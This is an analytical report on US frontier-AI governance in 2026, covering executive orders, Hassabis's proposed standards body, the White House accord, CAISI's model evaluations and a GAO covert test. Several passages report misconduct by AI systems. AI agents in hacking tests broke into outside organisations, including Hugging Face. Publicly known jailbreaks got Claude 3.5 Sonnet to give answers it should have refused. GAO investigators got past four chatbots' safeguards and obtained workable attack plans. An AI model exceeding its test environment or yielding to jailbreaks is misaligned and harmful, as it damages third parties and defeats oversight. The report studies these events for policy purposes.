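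Sean Cooksey of BGR called the signed order only a minor win for the tech industry. The government would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose the trusted partners, and the voluntary system could later become compulsory. He said Sacks "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. Of the objections Sacks took to the president, the order addressed only the one about delay, so Cooksey is right by that measure. His view is less convincing if we compare the order with the plan on May 6, when Hassett was talking about an FDA for AI. By the May 21 draft, the plan no longer gave the government power to block a release, a much bigger change than the loss of 60 days.

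### Pressure, dislike of regulation, or China

Three pieces of evidence suggest that industry pressure shaped the order. Trump cancelled within hours of a call from Sacks. The one substantial provision that changed was the one companies had complained about, and it changed in the direction they wanted. WIRED also reports that Trump waited for industry support before he signed.

But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the review would cover first, favoured the May draft, and some large companies later urged the White House to act. It is also debatable whether Sacks was acting for the industry. He was a technology investor who relayed companies' complaints, but he was also a presidential adviser who had long opposed this kind of rule. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires action by the industry itself, so a call from a sincere opponent of regulation meets it only if companies asked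 him to make it or shaped what he said. However, Semafor reports a wider push, which it says worked because Musk and others found allies on the National Economic Council and among Vance's staff.

Another possibility is that Trump needed no persuading. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation", and he had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His dislike would explain why one phone call could undo weeks of work. But it doesn't explain why his staff got as far as sending out invitations, or why he delayed the order on May 21 and then signed nearly the same text on June 2, since he presumably disliked regulation just as much on both days.

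Trump's own explanation was fear of losing ground to China, which fits the change in the window. If Mozilla's estimate of the closed American models' lead over open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, is right, a 90-day hold would use up nearly three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day hold about a quarter. But officials who wanted the review were also worried about China. They argued that, without it, China could use new American models to launch attacks on the United States. According to WIRED, Bessent's plans for talks with Beijing on a similar framework were also on hold until the administration had settled its own policy. So concern about China doesn't by itself favour one version of the order over the other.

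The China argument is also hard to separate from the lobbying, because Sacks made it to the president. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) noted that Trump had taken tech executives with him to a summit with Xi Jinping the week before. He was therefore hearing about China and from the industry at the same time. Someone who persuades a president with an argument he already half believes has still influenced him, but this is hard to distinguish from the president reaching the same conclusion alone, much as Kwak found it hard to tell cultural capture from ideology.

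There is good evidence that Sacks's call stopped the signing on May 21, and fairly good evidence that companies' complaints shortened the window. The evidence is much weaker on why the review was voluntary, narrow and under the NSA's control. Officials had settled those features by May 19, after weeks of talks with the companies, and the draft that Politico published dates from the end of those talks. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that the models' abilities mattered more than the accelerationists' "direct line" to the president. This persuasively explains why there was an order, but Mythos gave officials no particular reason to make the review voluntary.

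### What unnamed sources can support

The two texts are solid evidence, as are the public statements by Trump, Musk, Meta, Hassett and Sacks. Nearly everything else about the drafting comes from anonymous sources, including the request for 14 days and what Sacks said to the president. Several outlets reported the same story, but they may have had the same sources. For example, the three people who spoke to the Washington Post could be the three who described Sacks's call to Politico.

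Sources on the White House staff who had been surprised by the cancellation also had a reason to blame Sacks for it, and any source close to him had a reason to exaggerate what he won. The June claim that he secured a voluntary framework is the easiest of the sources' claims to check, and the leaked draft shows that it is at best misleading about when he did so.

Details also change when one outlet repeats another's reporting. Axios attributed the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to an unnamed source, but Lennett attributes it to the prominent tech figures who campaigned against the draft.

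Phone logs would show the order of the calls, and earlier drafts would show when the licensing ban and the NSA's role first appeared. The Presidential Records Act lets the public request a president's papers starting five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means 2034 at the earliest. He can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years.

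## Industry self-regulation and the September 2026 White House accord

Under the June order, federal agencies do the testing. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that a new self-regulatory organisation do it instead, funded mostly by the industry. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. Eleven weeks later, Trump and six companies signed a single page of promises that no such organisation backed.

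### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his plan on July 14. Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for months and had shown it to virtually every major lab. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan with those of his rivals by the institution each man wanted to copy. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a release from its first day. Altman wanted an international forum like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Hassabis wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

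In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body that would write benchmarks and class any model scoring above its thresholds as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model deceives people or bypasses its guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This rule would cover foreign and open-weight models, whereas the federal review leaves out American open-weight ones. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

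Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large amounts of computing are expensive. If five labs each paid $40 million a year, the body would have $200 million, twenty times CAISI's allocation, but each lab would supply a fifth of the budget. While membership was voluntary, a lab that disliked a result could leave and withdraw its share, and the staff would know that. Making the review compulsory would remove this threat, but the body would write its first tests during the voluntary stage, "in consultation with" the labs.

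Hassabis sees a problem with labs helping to write the tests for their own models, and he wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. How soon it could do so would depend on whether it could hire people away from the labs.

Exempting start-ups answers only part of the charge of regulatory capture, although The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that it sidesteps the charge. A start-up would be free of the review only until its model could compete with the leaders', which is when a 30-day wait would start to hurt it. Unlike a revenue test, though, the capability threshold would still cover a dangerous model from a small company.

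### The draft order that stalled

Days later the idea had support inside the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The plan would have given banks and AI labs a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks were worried about hacking, and labs were frustrated by the government's improvised interventions in June, when it cut off Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to change its Sol model before release. Officials had not settled which tests the body would run, who would pay for it, or how the SEC, which regulates securities markets, would handle AI companies that had not yet gone public.

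Hassabis hoped the U.S.-led AI watchdog he proposed would be running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, two people who had seen it told The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). By August 28 progress had reportedly stopped, while the White House considered banning Chinese open models, a move that Nvidia and other technology companies opposed (Hess, *US still pinning down AI approach*, 2026).

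Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) attributes the stall to Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who spoke to Trump. Yet Musk had called Hassabis's plan "a good starting point for discussions" in July, and Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also praised it. As with the June order, powerful industry figures were on both sides.

Politico published a draft of the June order, so anyone could compare it with the final text. Because nobody has published the August draft, outsiders can't tell whether the president's visitors stopped a regulator that could have blocked a model release or one that could only have offered advice.

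### Agents that broke out of their tests

Meanwhile, the companies were disclosing that their models had hacked into other organisations. To test hacking skill, a developer typically gives an AI agent a practice network to attack and a goal, such as retrieving a file, and lets the agent choose its own steps. If the practice network is accidentally left connected to the internet, the agent may attack outside computers to reach its goal.

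In the last week of July, OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed that their systems had broken into other companies during such tests, according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Leader Says Trump 'Too Busy Cashing In' to Regulate AI*. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face and also targeted an Australian government website, Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases and Meta had disclosed an incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

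Break-ins during testing expose a gap in both the federal review and Hassabis's plan. Each gives reviewers up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with partners or the public. An agent that escapes during the developer's own tests can do damage before that period begins. Catching it requires someone to watch the developer's internal work. Amodei proposed roughly this in September, when he offered outside evaluators desks inside his company.

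The disclosures also made the voluntary approach harder to defend. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, complained on August 3 about a "voluntary" review that no one had seen, and Ted Lieu, a fellow Democrat, pointed out that any company could ignore it. They were right about the review, though both had partisan reasons to attack Trump. In September former employees of AI companies warned that the technology threatened humanity's survival, and polls showed large majorities in favour of stricter rules. Trump had called doomsday fears "a hoax", and congressional elections were due in November.

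### One page, four layers

On September 29 Trump gave a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives and came out with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reprints most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

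1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and are supposed to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes what doesn't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
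4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 in that its controls apply during training, when the agents involved in the summer's incidents could already do harm. Mascellino connects the accord's clause on hacking to those incidents.

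The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor checks whether a company's controls are working as the company itself intended. If a developer decides to inspect one in every thousand agent sessions for signs of a break-in, the auditor can confirm that it does so, but nothing in the accord requires the auditor to judge whether inspecting one in ten would be safer. The auditor's report goes to the board, and the company doesn't have to show it to the government or the public.

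NDTV Profit notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. If each company chooses its own auditor, it can avoid strict ones. Something similar happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

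Several guests didn't sign, including Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon stands out because both had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so its missing signature is little evidence of whether it would let outsiders examine its models.

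Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It has no legal weight of its own, but a company that breaks it might still be sued. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue businesses for deceiving the public, and has used that power against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It could in principle sue a signatory that never hired an auditor. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce in court, because almost any control could be called robust.

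### Zuckerberg's draft

The accord was Zuckerberg's idea, according to Stan (2026) in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. She draws on Semafor, which had one source and two others who confirmed the story, and on Politico, which spoke to five people familiar with the meeting. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

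The sources are anonymous, and some of Semafor's may also have spoken to Politico. But nobody seems to have denied the story, whereas Musk and Meta quickly disputed reports about their part in cancelling the May signing. Zuckerberg also publicly defended the accord on the day, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

The accord's drafting is better evidence of industry influence than the drafting of the June order. Companies asked officials for changes to the order and got some of them, but the head of a company that the accord covers reportedly wrote its first version, and the president signed the result. If the Hindustan Times account is also right, Zuckerberg and Huang had already helped to stop an official plan for a regulator, and then supplied a replacement that didn't include a regulator. That would satisfy Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry acted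 intentionally and had some effect.

The other parts are less certain. Carpenter and Moss also require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, but the stalled regulator was itself largely an industry idea, which Sacks attacked as capture. Trump's dislike of regulation alone might have stopped it. The signatories also wanted different things. Amodei, who had been asking for binding law, signed but told reporters that the accord was only a start, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled. A short text without obligations suited both of them, and may have been the only kind that all six companies would have signed.

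### What has happened since

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. One of his vice chairs is FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, so an official who could punish companies for breaking their promises under the accord is also helping to manage it. Ferguson's role is also awkward because the FTC enforces antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors to set common standards could raise antitrust concerns.

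The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the force met the six signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
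| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, for example by looking at whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also be in place up to a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against, and the last item is only an aim. Some companies had little to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, and Anthropic was paying Accenture for the job. By early December, ten weeks after the lunch, the accord had produced a schedule, but none of its deadlines had arrived.

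### Brokers who police brokers

Hassabis and Bessent both looked to FINRA as a model, so its record is a fair test of their proposals. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses brokers and is funded by its members' fees. It oversees roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, and takes in well over $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times CAISI's allocation. Industry money can evidently fund supervision on a larger scale than Congress has ever funded for AI.

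FINRA's authority comes from law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong to it. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that it expels loses most of its business. It sometimes penalizes large members heavily. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, the share-trading app, to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty ever.

FINRA has been gentler with investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales. The legal scholar Andrew Tuch counted its sanctions against them and found very few. A low count can mean good behaviour or weak policing. FINRA may also have been right to concentrate on brokers who cheat pensioners, since a corporation that gets bad advice on a merger can sue for itself. Still, AI labs have more in common with investment banks than with small brokerages. They are rich, they employ most of the experts,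 and much of their work is hard for outsiders to judge.

A regulator with few members will also hesitate to expel one, and the member will know it. FINRA can expel one firm out of 3,300, and the firm's customers will find another broker within days. With six members, expelling one would remove a sixth of the industry's leaders and might take away a model that thousands of businesses and several government agencies rely on.

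A private AI body also couldn't simply take on FINRA's powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private organisation may not exercise government power unsupervised. An AI body that blocked releases would need supervision from a public agency with legal authority over models, and no agency clearly has that authority now.

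### Boeing's certifiers

Aviation law is stricter. Every new type of airliner needs a certificate from the FAA, which may delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, though the software relied on a single sensor at a time. After a faulty reading brought down a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months after the Lion Air flight. The two accidents killed 346 people.

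Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the certifying employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator hides what it knows from the legislature. In Boeing's case, the information never reached the FAA, so paying FAA officials to disclose more would not have helped.

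The accord improves on this arrangement in one way, because an external auditor is not the company's employee. Its internal team, though, would be in much the same position as Boeing's certifiers, with much less behind it:

| | Must companies take part? | Who pays the examiners? | Who sets the standard? | What happens after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposed body | Not at first; later yes, for frontier models | Mostly the industry | The body, at first with the labs' help | Eventually, no release in the United States |
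| White House accord | No | Not specified | Each company, with joint standards to follow | Nothing specified |
| FINRA | Yes, by law | Member firms | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Fines or expulsion |
| Boeing's delegated certification | Yes, by law | Boeing | The FAA | No certificate, or a grounded fleet |

The comparison with aircraft also fails because the risks of AI models can't be measured as precisely. American certification rules accept a failure that could destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this because they know how often parts break, but nobody can calculate the chance that a model will break into someone else's computer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and they prefer certifying a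 company's processes to certifying one version of a model. The accord's auditors would examine processes, so its design is sensible on this point.

### The best case for self-regulation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could be "a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem". Nguyen worked on AI at the National Security Agency and Tabassi at NIST. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves at a different pace from conventional rulemaking and that a FINRA for AI may be the best option available. A year earlier, the newspaper had published an argument for abolishing such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. A private body can also pay higher salaries than the civil service, which would ease the problem Karpf raised about evaluators who would rather work for the lab they evaluate.

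Companies have selfish reasons to police each other too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and grade them. The companies accepted this partly because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Insurers took the grades into account, so badly run plants paid more for insurance. AI labs are in a similar position, because if one lab's agents shut down a hospital, Congress is unlikely to regulate only that lab.

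Delegation has a better record in aviation than the 737 MAX alone suggests. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and no American airline had a mass-casualty crash between early 2009 and early 2025.

But the nuclear inspectors, FINRA and Boeing's certifiers all worked under an agency that could shut down a company's operations. The power companies let their rivals inspect them knowing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. Hassabis's plan would include something similar in its final stage, when a model has to pass before release, but only if Congress granted the authority. The accord has no such stage, and its clause on future legislation doesn't commit anyone to support a bill.

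Nguyen and colleagues propose making the early, voluntary years safer by changing who pays for what. Only non-industry money would fund the standards that define "safe", while the labs would pay for shared testing equipment. Each lab would commit money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, together for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Under the accord, a company can replace an auditor it dislikes without telling anyone why.

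## What government testing of frontier models has produced

The federal government has had its own testers since 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some of unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Only a few of those evaluations have led to a public report.

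### What the agreements allow

CAISI's agreements with five developers give it access to unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, as Knowledge Hub Media reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first to sign, promised in 2024 to let it test major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated those terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

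CAISI will test models from the three newest signatories, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Classified testing is useful because some of the most important questions have secret answers. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester needs to know which of its answers are right, and can't type the question into an ordinary website. But results from classified tests are hard to publish.

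The Congressional Research Service found no provision for public transparency in the 2024 agreements, and the 2026 announcements contained no commitment to it. CAISI also has a reason to be discreet, because a developer that dislikes what the agency publishes can withhold its next model from testing.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024

In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They assessed its skill in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the results with those of earlier models.

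The American testers gave the model 40 public hacking puzzles. It solved 13, and the best earlier model solved 14. It solved 90% of the British institute's easiest puzzles, against 82% for the best earlier model, and 36% of the puzzles at the next level, against 29%. The Americans also asked it to improve other machine-learning models, on a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 100 meant the best human result. It averaged 57, nine points more than the next-best model.

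The result on safeguards was worse. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused. The institutes published their findings on November 19, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model to customers on October 22. Other companies' models had the same weakness at the time, which may be why nobody treated it as a reason to delay the release.

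The institutes warned that they had limited time and resources, and they did not test for chemical weapons or measure uplift. But anyone can read and dispute their numbers, which is not possible for most of CAISI's later work on American models.

### Kimi K3, 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23 the same two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests of hacking skill.

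One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each task gives the model the flaw's location, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 did not reach the last stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

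The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to more than 40%. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a high success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. However, failed attempts would set off alarms in a real network, while the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert. The institutes concluded that K3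 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network.

The institutes also combined their results into a single scale, using a method from school testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way K3 was hosted limited the testers to some of their usual tests.

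The assessment left out biology and chemistry. The testers' only finding on safeguards was that K3's did not stop the model from attempting attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those scores measure what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. The main finding, that China's newest model was well behind America's best, was welcome news for the administration. The British institute's involvement is some reassurance that the administration's interest in the result didn't affect the numbers.

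### An order to stop publishing

By the time that assessment appeared, CAISI was supposed to have stopped issuing public reports. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the centre had received a directive to stop, amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

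The halt was not complete. Besides the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI has put its name to an evaluation of GLM-5.2, which came out only on June 16. Both models are Chinese, as were those in earlier public reports. For example, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1.

There are innocent reasons for publishing mostly about Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to assess adversaries' systems, and testers can download open-weight models without permission. Criminals might also learn which model to steal or trick from a public report that an American model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. But the pattern also spares American companies embarrassment and leaves Americans better informed about Chinese models than about the American ones they are more likely to use.

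It is harder to show that companies asked for the halt. On June 2 OpenAI had published a proposal that would have required developers to release CAISI's findings on their models, which suggests it did not want those findings withheld. Other companies may have felt differently in private. As far as the public evidence shows, the White House had its own reasons for wanting control.

The Associated Press reported other signs of that control. In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political officials or deference to the tech industry will soften CAISI's findings. Others think that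 closeness to the president could bring the unit the money and attention it lacks.

### The unpublished framework

Officials have been even more guarded about the framework for reviewing models. On August 3 a White House official said that it was complete and on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day the administration went through it with companies at staff-level meetings. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Forlini called the document a "current draft", so it isn't clear whether the companies could still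 change it.

On September 1, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over abuses of executive power, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records unless an exemption applies. The two sides reached an agreement on documents that month, but the government then declined to produce the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

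The refusal came on October 30. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported. They did have to give the plaintiffs an index describing each record, and the index gives away a good deal:

- The framework is a seven-page Word document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.
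- The only record that officials offered on the legal authority for the framework is a draft executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the signing.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

Officials sent the labs more than two such messages a week over twelve weeks. They said they withheld the messages partly because the names came from confidential customer lists that the labs had submitted. This suggests that a lab proposes customers and the government approves some of them, so both have a say in who gets the strongest hacking tools first. Officials produced no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order created. Either no written terms exist or the search missed them.

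The government says that releasing the records could do grave damage to national security, and the argument has some merit. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to identify companies that have a powerful hacking model before the public does. A description of the review procedure might help a foreign intelligence service work out when an unreleased model is on government computers. Developers may also share less about their products if a lawsuit could make that information public.

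In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy asks for the rules of the federal review process, not the classified benchmark or the threshold, so that Congress can oversee them, courts can review them, and an excluded company can find out why it was excluded. The group points out that OpenAI published a 37-page report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face within about six weeks. On the same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Outside researchers now know a lot about how that attack happened, but not whether the federal review would look for anything like it.

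The official who discussed the framework in August also weakened the security case for withholding it by implying that it was unclassified. "Just because things are unclassified", the official told reporters, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so it can apply only if somebody classified the framework between August and October or the official was wrong. It is also hard to believe that a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure, which officials had already discussed with several companies, contains nothing they could release. But a judge might reasonably let the government withhold the partners' names.

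Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies can't volunteer to follow rules they haven't read. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the charge of capture by checking whether the seven-page framework favours the companies that discussed it with officials. Politico's leak of the May draft let people compare that text with what companies had asked for. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on the exemptions.

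### The cost of saying no

A developer can legally decline to take part in the federal review. There is little direct evidence about whether declining would cause it problems, because no leading lab is known to have refused a government test. Meta has no announced agreement with CAISI and has suffered no known penalty for that, though it attended the August meeting.

The administration has also reportedly asked the labs to let American testers see new models before British testers do. The June order doesn't mention this, so a lab could refuse. If a lab agrees and its launch date is fixed, the British have less time to test. For example, if it sets aside 30 days for testing and gives the Americans the first 20, it leaves ten for the British institute, which has about eight times CAISI's budget. A lab might accept worse testing to stay on good terms with Washington.

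Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 gives any lab reason to think carefully about those terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of federal contracts. He issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3. Anthropic sued, claiming unlawful retaliation, but a federal appeals court ruled against it 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude was a national security risk.

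In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the law required the Pentagon to identify a threat and consider alternatives before acting, and that it had done so afterwards, if at all. They also thought the ruling would discourage safeguards, because the Pentagon could blacklist a developer for any safeguard it disliked. Several had held senior posts under Democratic presidents, but the dates are public, so their point about the order of events doesn't depend on their politics.

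The dispute was over contract terms, and Anthropic had not refused a test. The case is therefore evidence of what the government can do to a company it has quarrelled with, but only indirect evidence of what it would do to one that declined a review. Anthropic might fairly feel that it can't satisfy the government, since the Pentagon punished it in March for restricting Claude too much, and the Commerce Department forced its models off the market in June because the safeguards on one of them were too weak.

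That June directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. To get its models back, the company agreed to a repair and joint work on future protocols. It also promised to report malicious activity to the government and give designated government partners wider early access, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Because the government was blocking its main products at the time, Anthropic's agreement was not voluntary in the ordinary sense. OpenAI wasn't under an export order when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It complied, but objected that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

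The government is not an ideal judge of who should get access to a model, because it is also a customer concerned about its own access. In the spring, it opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos Preview with 70 more organisations, beyond the 50 that already had it, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them and the government too, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

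### A test without permission

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling the companies that make them. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to plan attacks with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had requested the work, and GAO published its report on November 18.

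GAO's investigators chose the four chatbots using surveys and web traffic. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). Each chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past the safeguards of all four and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They filled gaps using outside sources and their own experience, then had experts check the resulting plans, which GAO judged largely viable. GAO withheld the prompts and methods and didn't identify which chatbot had produced which plan.

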